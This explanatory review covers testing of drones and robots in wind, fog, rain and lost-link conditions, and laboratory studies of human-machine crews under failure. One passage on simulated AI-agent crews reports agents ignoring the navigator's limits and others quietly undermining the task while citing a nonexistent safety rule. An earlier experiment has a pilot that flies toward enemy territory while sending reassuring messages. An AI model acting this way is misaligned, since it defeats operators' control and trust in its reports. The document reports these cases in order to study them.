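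For the real flights, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the wind estimator on about ten minutes of flight data and did not change the route program. With fans producing wind of up to about 7.2 m/s, the full system succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, compared with 13 for the version that only cancelled the wind's push, and 11 and 10 for two established navigation programs. The full system's advantage over the established programs is fairly convincing, but its advantage over the simpler version is less so, because two equally good systems flown 20 times each would differ by five or more successes about one time in eight.

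The estimator measures only the wind where the drone is, so it gives no warning when the drone is about to leave the shelter of a building. *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), a report for the FAA by ASSURE, a group of US universities, describes computer simulations of wind in New York, Chicago, Los Angeles and Dallas. The simulated wind changed abruptly over short distances, especially at the corners of tall buildings, where the report recommends wide arcs instead of right-angle turns. WAND was trained in wind that was the same everywhere on the course at any moment, and Tang and colleagues leave systematic tests in uneven wind to future work.

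### Learning from the first push

A drone can anticipate uneven wind by remembering what caused trouble before. In *Don't Fool Me Twice*, Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for a simulated drone in a warehouse where fans, vents and windows blow air across the aisles.

The drone first makes a calm run to measure how far it normally strays from its path. When it later strays further than that, the system saves the camera images, writes a short description of the drift, and gives both to a vision-language model, which names the most likely cause, such as a fan. The system then fits a map of the disturbance around that object. For a single point, the push falls off with horizontal distance r as e^(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a fitted width. If ℓ is 1 metre, 61% of the push remains at 1 metre and 14% at 2 metres. When the drone next detects something that looks like a fan,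 it plans around the expected push.

Ravie and colleagues got far fewer false suspicions when they asked the model only after a disturbance. When they asked it for possible dangers every four seconds, it listed 30 to 40 in a 40-second flight that had a single real cause. After a disturbance, the best of the four models named fewer than two objects on average, with 86% precision.

They then compared whole systems in randomized flights. The simplest baseline avoided solid obstacles and ignored wind. Two other baselines queried the vision-language model about dangers in advance, and two simplified versions of the new system kept a fixed distance from known causes.

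| System | Drones that survived | Total drift in successful flights |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids solid obstacles only | 40.9% | 10.3 m |
| Predicts dangers and maps their effect | 59.1% | 8.0 m |
| Predicts dangers and keeps clear of them | 54.5% | 10.2 m |
| Learns from disturbances, keeps 1.5 m away | 68.2% | 12.9 m |
| Learns from disturbances, keeps 2.5 m away | 72.7% | 7.4 m |
| Learns from disturbances and maps their effect | 81.8% | 2.9 m |

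Ravie and colleagues report 25 trials, but the survival percentages match whole numbers of survivors only if there were 22. In that case the full system survived 18 times, the next best 16 and the simplest 9. Learning from disturbances clearly beats ignoring wind, but two extra survivors are weak evidence that mapping the effect works better than keeping a fixed distance. Ravie and colleagues also write in their conclusion that the full system cut drift more than threefold compared with the next best method, but a drop from 7.4 metres to 2.9 is a factor of about 2.6.

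The approach is limited outdoors because the drone can learn from a first push only if it survives and the cause is visible. A gust coming over a roof is invisible. The four vision-language models also run in their makers' data centres, so without a connection the drone could still avoid causes it had already learned but could not use the models to identify new ones.

Ravie and colleagues also tested a real wheeled robot, this time by disturbing its sensors. The robot estimated its motion by tracking visible features between camera frames, aided by a depth sensor and a motion sensor. Plain bedsheets hung near the turns of a narrow corridor gave the camera few features to track, and in other runs pocket torches dazzled the infrared depth sensor. The system treated a jump in the uncertainty of the robot's estimated position like a push from a fan, and learned to avoid views that caused such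 jumps.

With the bedsheets, the share of matched features that were geometrically consistent rose from 0.28 to 0.45, and the time the robot spent with a poor estimate of its position fell from 8.3 seconds to 3.7. These averages come from 40 successful runs and exclude any in which the robot got lost. Results varied greatly between runs. Fresh snow and thick smoke also give a camera little to follow, so a similar method might help there, but a test with bedsheets cannot show how much.

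### A detector in fog

Fog degrades camera images much more than wind does. ASSURE reports a test in which researchers adapted YOLOv11, a widely used object detector, to spot other drones in the air in clear images of a virtual city, and then added fog of three densities. They measured its performance with mAP50, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

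| Fog | Detection score (mAP50) | BRISQUE (lower means better quality) | DBCNN (higher means better quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.974 | 13.3 | 0.618 |
| Light | 0.951 | 10.6 | 0.646 |
| Moderate | 0.938 | 19.3 | 0.630 |
| Heavy | 0.548 | 26.2 | 0.574 |

The detector lost less than 4 points out of 100 between clear air and moderate fog, but 39 points between moderate and heavy fog. A crew that tried it only in light fog could badly overestimate how well it works in heavy fog. The exact figures would differ for people on the ground, who have a different shape and background, and for real fog, which is patchy and wets the lens. The advantage of artificial fog is that researchers can add more of it without changing anything else in the scene.

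The last two columns of the table show scores from BRISQUE and DBCNN, two programs that rate image quality without a reference image for comparison. A drone could use such a score as a run-time monitor, to warn the operator when its pictures are too poor to trust. Both programs rated heavy fog, the most important case, as worst. But both rated light fog as better than clear air, and DBCNN did the same for moderate fog. ASSURE suggests that fog may smooth away fine noise that BRISQUE counts as a defect. Such a monitor could plausibly catch a severe failure, but the scores in the table are averages over hundreds of images, and a threshold could easily misclassify a single frame.

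Other sensors can help when a camera fails. According to ASSURE, radar works through fog and dust. A long-range unit can detect objects more than 250 metres away, but it is bulky and expensive for a small drone. A lightweight lidar measures distances of up to 40 metres to within 1 or 2 centimetres, but it needs a clear line of sight. These are general specifications, so a crew would still need to measure how much each range shrinks in the rain or smoke it expects.

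### A wet day before hurricane season

Real rain is harder to arrange than artificial fog. The US weather agency NOAA drops small Black Swift S0 drones from its hurricane-research aircraft to measure pressure, temperature, humidity and wind inside storms. Each drone has a wingspan of about 1.4 metres, unfolds from a tube after launch, costs about $20,000 and flies only once.

The S0 had flown in storms before the agency tested it in rain under controlled conditions. NOAA (2023) describes a flight of an hour and 11 minutes in Tropical Storm Tammy, as low as 100 feet above the sea. But a drone can survive a storm and still send back wrong readings. In a hurricane the rain, wind and turbulence change together, so any of them could have caused an odd reading.

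FedScoop's *Simultaneous drones, better data* (2026) describes the team's test flight off Florida on April 7, 2026. The researchers were pleased to see drizzle because it had never rained during their spring tests in about five years. Josh Wadler, a meteorologist at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, said they wanted to know whether rain affected data quality. Forecasters ask how far they can trust the newer instruments, and the team needed to test this outside a hurricane.

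The flight director looked for *stratiform* rain, which is light and steady, and steered around *convective cells*, where air rises and sinks violently. This was mainly to protect the crew, but it also improved the experiment by providing rain without much turbulence. The aircraft flew a box-shaped pattern to collect comparison data at four angles to the wind. The crew also released several small instruments that take readings as they fall, including the parachute-borne dropsonde, which NOAA trusts and often uses to check new devices. Two S0 drones left the aircraft five minutes apart, in the team's second attempt to fly two at once.

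The S0's wind probe measures air pressure through several small holes, and rainwater in a hole could distort the reading. Unmanned Systems Technology (2026) calls the probe the only small-drone instrument in use that measures well enough in heavy precipitation for hurricane research, though that description probably comes from the maker.

ECO Magazine's *NOAA and Black Swift Technologies Achieve Dual-Altitude Drone Flight in Hurricane Lala* reports that in the spring tests two drones flew through significant precipitation for over two hours and sent their data to the National Hurricane Center. In Hurricane Lala, one S0 later flew for a record 136 minutes, and a small radar that controls height allowed sustained flight 10 metres above the waves. These flights are good evidence that the aircraft and its link keep working in rain. ECO Magazine does not compare wet and dry readings, so Wadler's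 question remains open. NOAA estimates in *New drone data improves hurricane intensity forecasts* that S0 data can improve the accuracy of its intensity forecasts by 10%, which suggests that the readings are useful overall.

The results apply only partly to a search drone. Operators aboard the larger aircraft pilot the S0, which stays close enough to keep the radio link strong. A multicopter that avoids obstacles by itself depends on sensors that can give false readings in rain, and Amazon delivery drones have crashed in rain.

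### Breaking the link on purpose

Engineers can disrupt a link in several ways. Switching off the transmitter shows whether the lost-link procedure starts and what the machine then does. An *attenuator* fitted between a radio and its antenna weakens the signal by a set amount. In open air, received power falls with the square of the distance, so cutting it by a factor of 100 (20 decibels) imitates a drone ten times farther away. A *network emulator* is a program that delays or discards messages according to a rule. Engineers can also fly the drone behind a real building, which is the most realistic method but the hardest to repeat.

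Switching off the transmitter can be the easiest test for a machine to pass. If the link to an ArduPilot rover repeatedly drops for four seconds and returns for one, no outage reaches the software's default five-second limit, although the operator has no contact 80% of the time. The rover would pass a test with the transmitter off, and only a test with an emulator or a real obstruction would reveal this problem. The emulator also has to drop many messages in a row. If it drops each message at random, independently of the others, it produces the kind of loss that is easiest to tolerate according to control theory.

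Crews can also try to keep the link working. A relay drone halfway between the pilot and the search drone halves the distance of each hop, so each receiver gets four times the power in open air. But messages now have to get through both hops, and if each hop delivers 95% of them, only about 90% arrive. In a *mesh network*, every machine can forward messages for the others, so there may be more than one route. With two separate 90% routes, at least one would deliver a message 99% of the time if they fail independently. They may not, because a single hill or rainstorm can disrupt both.

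Airborne relays also need batteries and must hold position in the same wind as the search drone. Ground robots can drop relays behind them, as teams have done in underground contests. A cheaper precaution is a second radio that carries little data over a long distance. ASSURE gives a range of 2 to 15 kilometres for one such technology, LoRa. Such a radio can carry a position report or a command to return home, but not video.

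Range figures need a description of the surroundings. The S0's communications reached a record 247 miles (about 400 kilometres) in 2025, according to Unmanned Systems Technology, but a drone in a basement may lose its link after two walls.

If the link fails anyway, the machine follows its lost-link procedure, which is harder to choose for a group of machines. For swarms under attack or in other difficult conditions, ASSURE recommends a series of fallbacks. The drones first hover or land. If there isn't room for all of them to land, they switch to stored settings suited to the situation, and then to slower flight or simpler ways of avoiding one another. As a last resort, ASSURE considers drones that can survive light bumps.

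### Finding the way out

None of the standard procedures works well when a drone loses its link in a tunnel or basement. Without satellite positioning, it cannot use the ordinary return function, and if it hovers or lands, it stays out of reach with its pictures still on board. Voigt and Surmann (2026), in *A 360-Degree Vision Dataset for Learning Yaw Control on GPS-Denied Micro-UAVs*, propose that the drone instead steer by camera towards open space.

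They needed pictures labelled with the correct direction. A pilot flew a 425-gram drone with a 360-degree camera along the way out of mines, industrial sites and a fire-training centre, always facing the exit, so the middle of each panorama shows the right direction. A program cuts out an ordinary camera view at a chosen angle from the middle and labels it with the turn needed to face the middle again. A view cut 30 degrees to the left, for example, gets the label "turn 30 degrees right". About two hours of video, including some recorded on a tripod where flying was not allowed, yielded 181,090 labelled views.

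The best network was wrong by about 10 degrees on average on pictures held back from training. These test pictures were a tenth of all the frames, which were taken only a third of a second apart. If both sets came from the same flights, many test pictures would be nearly identical to training pictures, and the error in a new building would probably be larger. The worst errors came from glare and reflections, which the network mistook for openings, and from places with several possible exits. The network also has no memory, so the drone can fly into the same dead end twice.

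Voigt and Surmann then tried the network on a different drone, a small DJI Tello, in a laboratory that was new to the network. The drone moved forward at a constant speed, followed the network's turns and passed through a doorway without a collision. It sent its video over Wi-Fi to a separate computer, which ran the network and sent back the turns, so cutting the link would have ended the test. Voigt and Surmann describe this as a check of the network rather than a demonstration of recovery. They also timed the network on hardware that a drone could carry. It took about 1.5 milliseconds per picture on a small graphics processor and 45 to 112 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi-class computer, so running it on board looks feasible. The next step is to run it on the drone with the Wi-Fi off.

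Srivastava and colleagues tested two ways to choose routes for robots that may never return, when the base learns only whether each one does. One method sends a better, more expensive robot whenever the map stops improving. The other makes the robots take more risk as losses rise, on the reasoning that early losses are often the only sign of where the danger lies. In 25 simulated trials on a 10-by-10 grid, the first method improved the map fastest and the second lost the fewest robots.

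They also simulated teams that shared a fixed budget of 105 steps. Fifteen robots taking 7 steps each mapped the hazards better than three robots taking 35. Much of this difference comes from the assumption that a cheap robot has a 10% chance of breaking down at each step for reasons unrelated to any hazard. Even on safe ground, a robot would then complete 7 steps 48% of the time, 15 steps 21% of the time and 35 steps only 2.5% of the time. With more reliable robots, longer routes might work just as well.

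At that breakdown rate, a missing robot is also a poor clue to danger, because 79% of robots would fail to return even from a safe 15-step route. A robot's return is much more informative. If a hazard would destroy a robot 90% of the time, a return is nine times as likely from a safe route as from a route with one such hazard. The simulation cannot show whether real robots in rubble break down at anything like this rate. The system has no learned components.

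*Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (Shakeel, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated, learning-based system that moves rescue drones between areas as needs change. A high-altitude aircraft surveys the disaster, scores each area and sends the drones their instructions. Poor radio coverage raises an area's need for help and lowers the score of a drone working there. The aircraft also waits until its learned model is at least 90% confident about every area, although a model can be confident and wrong in conditions it was not trained on. The system depends on the link between the aircraft and the drones, so it deals with a weak link but not a lost one.

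### Weather, link loss and learning in one test

| Study | Weather | Link | Learned component | Flown or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connell and colleagues | Wind up to 12.1 m/s | Not tested | Flight controller | Flown |
| Habel and colleagues | Fan wind up to 3.5 m/s | Not tested | Velocity planner | Flown |
| *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Gusts up to 2.5 m/s | Not tested | Flight controller | Flown |
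| Tang and colleagues | Fan wind up to about 7.2 m/s | Not tested | Wind estimator and route program | Both |
| Ravie and colleagues | Simulated air currents | Not tested | Vision-language model | Drone simulated, ground robot real |
| ASSURE, fog test | Artificial fog | Not tested | Object detector | Simulated images |
| NOAA's 2026 rain flights | Real rain | In use throughout | None described | Flown |
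| Voigt and Surmann | None | Designed for loss, but Wi-Fi stayed on | Steering network | Flown |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Only as a breakdown rate | None, by design | None | Simulated |
| Shakeel and colleagues | Only as part of a difficulty score | Weak but working | Disaster mapping and coordination | Simulated |

None of these ten studies tests a learned component in bad weather with the link cut. They are not a survey of the field, but they show why separate tests may be misleading. The steering network of Voigt and Surmann assumes that another program holds the drone steady by following features in the camera image. The ground robot of Ravie and colleagues lost track of its own motion when such features disappeared. In a smoke-filled basement without a radio link, the drone could lose both its way and its ability to hold steady for the same reason, and neither test would have predicted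 this. WAND's wind estimate has a similar dependence, since it uses a velocity that comes partly from lidar. If rain corrupts the lidar data, the drone may lean against wind that is not there.

ASSURE points out that nobody can test every combination of faults and conditions, because their number grows too quickly. Testing a small set is practical. Wind on or off, the link on or off, and a learned or conventional controller make eight combinations. Twenty flights of each would make 160, twice as many as Habel and colleagues flew. ASSURE also describes a safe way to introduce a fault in flight, used on a fixed-wing aircraft with a learned controller. Software reduced the effect of the rudder by 0%, 50% and then 100% on successive laps of the same course. Engineers could weaken a radio link in the same gradual way while the fans are running, with a safety pilot on a separate radio.

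## Laboratory experiments on human-machine teams under failure

Tests with a wind tunnel or fog filter can show when a machine fails, but not whether its crew would notice. IDA, a US defence research institute, argues that evaluators need objective, mission-related measures of the team as well as separate tests of the person and the machine.

Researchers usually measure recovery time, workload, trust and joint performance by giving a small team a simulated mission and breaking something at a chosen moment. They may freeze a display, stop a teammate from answering, feed the team a wrong recommendation or cut a communication channel. The computer logs every message and control input, so researchers can time the recovery from the moment the failure began. Questionnaires such as NASA-TLX, which asks about mental demand, time pressure and effort, measure workload. Trust can be measured by questionnaire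 or from behaviour, such as how often an operator does the machine's job by hand. The measure of joint performance is usually a mission score.

### A drone crew with a synthetic pilot

Cooke (2019), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes a simulated drone crew at Arizona State University. A navigator plans the route, a pilot flies it and a photographer takes pictures of targets on the ground. Each depends on the others. For example, the pilot needs speed and altitude limits from the navigator and has to agree on settings with the photographer.

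In some crews, a program takes the pilot's place and communicates by text chat. This *synthetic teammate* contains 2,459 if-then rules and about 58,000 stored facts. Its human teammates cannot see why it acts as it does. People working with a trained person detector face a similar problem, although the synthetic teammate is not a learned component in that sense.

In the first experiment, 30 crews flew without deliberate failures. The pilot was synthetic in ten crews, an ordinary participant in another ten, and an experienced experimenter in the remaining ten. The experimenter followed a script for passing on information at the right time, and those crews scored highest. The other two groups did not differ significantly in overall score, though with only ten crews in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Crews with the synthetic pilot were less efficient at each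 target, and their efficiency fell as the missions went on.

The synthetic pilot rarely anticipated what its teammates needed. It sent fewer status updates than the human pilots, and its crews had to repeat more requests for information. Lematta (2019) notes in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* that the human teammates seemed to pick up the same habit. This would be worse over a slow radio link, because every extra question adds a round-trip delay.

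A second experiment, described by Lematta, added the failures. In it, 44 students formed 22 pairs of navigator and photographer. Their pilot was a trained researcher in another room who imitated the synthetic teammate, an arrangement known as a *Wizard of Oz* experiment. This let the researcher fail in the same way at the same target for every crew. The students believed that the pilot was software. In an earlier experiment, pairs who thought their human pilot was synthetic reported less workload and made more suggestions.

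Each crew flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. The first mission had no failures. Every later mission had one display failure and one pilot failure, and the tenth also had a simulated cyberattack.

| Failure | What happened | What the crew had to do | Share overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Flight information disappeared from the photographer's or pilot's screen | Send the missing values by chat | 65% |
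| Pilot | The pilot misunderstood a waypoint, or flew on before the photographer had a picture | Keep repeating the instruction, or order the pilot back | 64% |
| Cyberattack | The pilot flew towards enemy territory while sending normal-looking messages | Contact the intelligence officer | 41% |

Each crew faced one attack, and nine of the 22 crews (41%) stopped it. The attack came near the end of a session that lasted about seven hours, including breaks, and no crew had seen one before. Surprise, tiredness and the pilot's reassuring messages could each have contributed to the failures, but the design cannot separate their effects.

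Crews got better at overcoming display failures over the ten missions but worse at overcoming pilot failures. Some of the improvement probably came from practice, because earlier all-human crews in the same simulator took about four missions to reach their best level. Practice cannot explain why crews got worse at handling pilot failures. Trust in the pilot also fell over time, and Cooke suggests that the response to pilot failures may depend more on attitude and trust. A navigator who no longer trusts the pilot may well stop repeating instructions.

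To measure how fast crews responded, Cooke's group recorded who was messaging whom in each second, along with changes to the controls and the aircraft. They then calculated the *entropy* of these patterns over a moving window of time:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the window that the crew spends in pattern i. If the navigator messages the pilot for the whole window, H is 0. If the crew divides the window equally among four patterns, H is 2. A surge in this kind of variation shows the crew reorganising itself, and the *reorganisation time* runs from the start of the failure to the peak of the surge.

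Crews that overcame pilot failures tended to reorganise their controls and flying quickly. In crews that overcame display failures, communication took longer to peak, perhaps because someone had to keep sending the missing values. A faster reaction is therefore not always better, and a test that rewarded only speed could penalise a crew that responded well. Cooke reports the direction of these differences but no times in seconds.

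Lematta gives a time-based score for the work at each target. The score starts at 1,000 and loses one point for every second the crew spends near the target, plus another 200 if the crew misses the picture. The best group of crews averaged 904 and the weakest 829. If they missed no pictures, the best group spent about 96 seconds near each target and the weakest about 171. These averages cover all targets, including the many where nothing failed.

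Most missions included two failures. The best group also overcame more of them, at 1.8 per mission against 1.1 for the weakest. But the researchers had used the number of failures overcome to sort crews into groups, so some of this gap was bound to appear. Lematta then tested whether better crews tried more new ways of communicating. The best group sent about 46 novel messages per mission, the middle group 22 and the weakest 36. Novel messages might help a crew that knows what it is looking for, but given these figures, a high count could equally mean that a crew is struggling.

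Crews could overcome a display failure only by using the chat, which worked throughout the experiment. A storm that disrupts a drone's status display may also disrupt the radio the crew would use to share the missing values. The 65% therefore applies to a crew that has lost information from the display but can still use the chat.

### How much to leave to the machine

A crew can also reduce its workload by letting the software decide more. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, tested four levels of autonomy with people who each supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew themselves and photographed possible targets. The operator had to make sure each target was correctly marked as friendly, enemy or neutral, and at the end had to choose the route with no enemies for a convoy.

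Each person flew a five-minute mission at every level, in varying order. The drones missed two targets per mission and, at the three levels where they also classified targets, mislabelled two. That made them about 92% reliable at each job, and the participants knew to expect roughly 90%.

| Level | What the software did with a target | What the operator did | Wrong route chosen | Rated effectiveness (out of 5) |
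|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Photographed it | Classified it | 4 of 41 | 3.7 |
| Advice | Suggested a type | Classified it | 0 of 41 | 3.3 |
| Consent | Selected a type in advance | Confirmed or changed it | 1 of 41 | 4.1 |
| Veto | Classified it and filed it as solved | Could review it | 2 of 41 | 3.7 |

Operators identified more targets correctly at the consent and veto levels than at the other two, with less stress and a lower workload. But as the level of automation rose, they left more of the software's wrong labels uncorrected. At the veto level they also found the fewest targets that the drones had missed. Consent looks like the best compromise, because it keeps most of the gain while requiring the operator to look at every target.

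The route choices are less informative because, if four mistakes were equally likely to fall under the manual or the advice level, all four would fall under the same level one time in eight. A five-minute mission also gives an operator little time to become bored or complacent, which is when the veto level would be most dangerous. Rebensky and colleagues removed six of the original 49 participants because their trust ratings or use of manual photography were far from the average, but designers most need to know about people who trust a drone far too much or far too little.

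The division of roles may matter as much as the level of autonomy. In a 2019 experiment, 24 people, each with a human or software teammate, controlled several simulated vehicles defending a base. Either the operator directed the teammate or each had a separate role. Separate roles improved performance on every measure and reduced workload. Performance was similar with human and software teammates, but people communicated more with the human one and rated it as more trustworthy and reliable. For a search, this would favour giving the software a standing job, such as monitoring the battery and the route home, over assigning it tasks one by one.

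### How many machines one person can run

Rebensky and colleagues chose four drones because earlier research had found that operators struggle with three or more. A simple formula gives a first estimate for any system. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, define *neglect time* as how long a machine can be expected to work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* as how long an operator needs on average to restore or maintain good performance. The number of machines that one operator can handle, called the *fan-out*, is then

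machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other machines the operator can attend to while the first works alone, and the 1 counts the first machine. If each drone works alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others in the meantime, or five drones in total.

Gusty wind shortens neglect time because the drone needs help sooner, and delayed video lengthens interaction time because each correction takes longer. If neglect time falls to 60 seconds and interaction time rises to 90, the fan-out is 60/90 + 1, or about 1.7. An operator with two such drones would leave each waiting for 30 seconds in every three minutes. Five drones would need three operators, even if the operators could share the drones perfectly.

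The formula overestimates the fan-out because it leaves out the time an operator spends deciding which machine to help and working out what it is doing. Crandall and colleagues call this *switching time*. Suppose it adds 10 seconds to each interaction. The good-weather cycle still lasts 150 seconds, but each drone now needs 40 seconds of the operator's time, so the fan-out drops from 5 to 3.75. In the bad conditions it drops from 1.7 to 1.5.

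Crandall and colleagues replace the averages with probabilities taken from logs of real operators, including the probability that they help a given machine first. Their model still assumes that the machines work independently. In a storm, one gust front could hit all five drones at once. If each then needs 90 seconds of the operator's attention, the last one waits six minutes, a delay that can't be predicted from average neglect times.

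### Advice for a rescue team in Minecraft

A machine can also join a team as an adviser. The US defence research agency DARPA funded a four-year programme called ASIST (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams) to develop software that watches a human team and suggests how its members could work together better. According to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), the programme produced data from 1,160 games of Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks.

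In the programme's third study, teams of three players searched a partly collapsed building (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, 2023). The medic could diagnose injuries, the engineer could see which structures were about to collapse, and the fastest player carried a heartbeat sensor to find victims. Two players had to be close to a critically injured victim to stabilise them. One of the scenarios had 35 victims, according to *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025). Each team played two missions of up to 17 minutes.

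Six research groups supplied advisers, which sent 2,067 messages across 232 missions, or about nine per mission. Bendell and colleagues sorted the messages by purpose and compared the mix each team received with the results of its final mission. Among teams with one particular adviser, those that received a larger share of information-sharing messages scored higher (a correlation of 0.54), and those that received more motivational messages scored lower (−0.56). The most common motivational message told the team to keep going and do its best teamwork. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* also reports that motivational messages had negative effects, while facts sent to the right person at the right time helped.

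The correlations cannot establish that generic encouragement distracts a busy team, though this is plausible, because an adviser may send more encouragement to a team that is already losing. Reverse causation probably also explains why teams placed fewer markers on the shared map when one adviser sent more reminders about markers. Some of the correlations are probably due to chance, since each covers only about 14 teams and Bendell and colleagues, who call their analysis exploratory, looked at many combinations.

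Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, reanalysed 222 missions by 111 teams from the same study. Some of these teams had a human adviser, and some had no adviser. A program sorted the missions into eight groups by the players' words, without seeing their scores, yet the groups' average scores ranged from 421 to 635. From the first tenth of the transcript, the program could predict a mission's final group 47% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the largest group. After three tenths, it was right 76% of the time. An adviser could use these predictions to spot a struggling team in time to help, though the program would need new examples for each kind of mission.

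Teams without an adviser moved from the weakest communication pattern to the best in 8.1 steps on average, where a step is a tenth of a mission. The average was 11.2 steps with the University of Southern California's adviser, 12.7 with a human adviser and 20.1 with one of Carnegie Mellon's advisers. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues attribute the unadvised teams' lead to an uneven distribution of good teams, since 16 of the 28 unadvised missions fell into the three best groups, compared with 9 of the 28 missions with the Southern California adviser.

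This explanation is uncertain. The groups are based on what players said during the missions, after the advisers had begun sending messages, so poor advice could have put teams into the weaker groups. The difference could also be due to chance, since it is between the highest of eight conditions and one of the two lowest.

The evidence that the Southern California adviser helped has a similar weakness. After its 80 messages, teams moved to a better group 26 times and to a worse one 16 times, but weak teams have more room to improve. A future study could resolve this by measuring each team in a practice mission before assigning the advisers.

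### Testing the team when the machine is wrong

None of the experiments so far fully shows how a crew performs when its detector is wrong, compared with a crew that has no detector. Any rescue service should ask about this before buying one. In Rebensky and colleagues' experiment, the drones found the targets even at the manual level, so no crew worked without a detector.

*Joint activity testing*, developed at Ohio State University, measures how well people and a machine perform together as the challenge increases, according to Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*. Testers choose cases in which the machine is right, partly right or badly wrong. People work through them with and without the machine, and the testers keep the results for each kind of case separate. The pattern of results can help them judge how the team would cope with cases outside the test. Ohio State University's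 *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* adds that the method measures *brittleness*, the tendency of performance to collapse when conditions become difficult.

The largest such test, described in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), involved nurses rather than rescue crews. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern for each patient, and good performance meant high concern for emergencies and low concern for the rest. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data, and with both the prediction and the notes.

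Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The misleading predictions consistently led them to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Many of these were routine cases that people judged easily on their own, so the AI impaired an ability they already had.

The notes did little to protect the participants. According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), they saw the prediction as a solid red bar, which overwhelmed the notes even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Drone software may create the same problem if it draws a bright box around a possible survivor and relies on the operator to check the pixels inside.

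An average can hide this damage. Suppose an accurate prediction improves performance by 60%, a misleading one reduces it by 108%, and people alone do equally well on both kinds of case. If one prediction in ten is misleading in fair weather, performance improves by 43% on average. If unfamiliar weather raises the misleading share to four in ten, performance falls by 7% on average, and a test run only in fair weather would miss this loss.

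A fire service could apply the same method to recorded drone flights. The detector would mark a person correctly in some recordings, and in others it would mark the wrong roof on the right street or miss someone lying in haze. Some crews would watch with the detector and others without it. Morey and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are slow, expensive and difficult to design, but running the detector alone on the same recordings would not show whether crews stop looking when it marks nothing.

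### Crews made of AI agents

Language-model agents are a cheaper way to test many combinations of failures. *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness* (Volkova, 2026) simulates a crew with the same three roles as the Arizona State experiments, but AI agents fill all three. The simulation also models a human operator. Volkova changes one factor at a time, such as the fuel level, the state of communications or the operator's expertise, and scores the event log for ten kinds of risk.

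In the first results, with a model called Gemma-4, three of the 22 combinations tested had a significant effect. Changing the fuel level reduced the risk of missed anomalies by a reported 160.7% but increased the risk of inadequate supervision by 54.7%. An ordinary risk cannot fall by more than 100%, so the direction of the first effect is more useful than its size until Volkova explains the scale. Volkova concludes that no single change makes every kind of failure less likely, so a single safety score may be misleading.

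The logs also contained failures that nobody had programmed. Some agents chose efficient but unsafe routes and ignored the navigator's limits. Others followed the route but positioned the aircraft so that the photographer could not take the picture, sometimes citing a safety rule that did not exist. A human crew would find the second kind of failure harder to catch because the aircraft appears to follow instructions.

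Agents that work well with copies of themselves may do worse alongside different agents. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) tests agents that keep small drones apart in simulated traffic. Training on example decisions reduced near-collisions, both among the agents themselves and with aircraft that followed fixed rules. Another method, which trained on preferences between possible actions, produced the fewest near-collisions among the agents in one crowded scenario but was less robust with rule-following aircraft in the same airspace. Agencies that bring different drones to the same disaster would need to test them together.

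*Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) introduces a simulated benchmark for drone missions and warns against treating a high score as evidence of readiness for real flights. The models it considers typically need a connection to a distant data centre, as do the vision-language models in Ravie and colleagues' warehouse simulation.

A person may also have to approve what the agents propose. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey, recommends that benchmarks measure this burden. By the fan-out formula, an operator who could handle five drones with 30-second interactions can handle only 3.7 if approving a plan adds 15 seconds to each interaction.

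### From students to tired responders

The results of these experiments may not apply to responders who are cold, short of sleep and looking for a missing child, because most participants were students or other volunteers working at screens. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes the ASIST teams as having minimal expertise in the task. Language-model agents resemble a real crew even less. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* compares its simulated rescuers with ASIST's human data and gives the agents a version of the survey the human teams took, but an agent's answers about workload are not evidence of strain.

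Cooke replies that a laboratory makes it possible to score the result, because the experimenter knows where every target is. After a real search, nobody may know how many people the crew missed. This is a good reason to run laboratory experiments, but it does not show that their results apply in the field. For field use, Cooke proposes measuring how quickly a team responds to a disturbance and returns to stable working. This measure does not require knowing the targets, but the slow but successful responses to display failures show that such times need careful interpretation.

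Morey and colleagues argue that expertise offers less protection against an AI tool's mistakes than people expect, and that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from them. Their clinical experiment gives this limited support, because only 12 of its 462 participants were licensed nurses. A study would need many more experienced staff to show whether they recover better.

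Researchers have also used their methods outside the laboratory, with professionals. Sandra Hinski, at Arizona State, turned the experimenter's coordination script into a guide that intensive-care doctors studied for 5 to 10 minutes before leading a mock resuscitation. Brewer, Baker and colleagues measured team trust in teams operating crewed and robotic vehicles during live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 (*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*). Neither project tested whether the percentages found in the laboratory hold for disaster crews.

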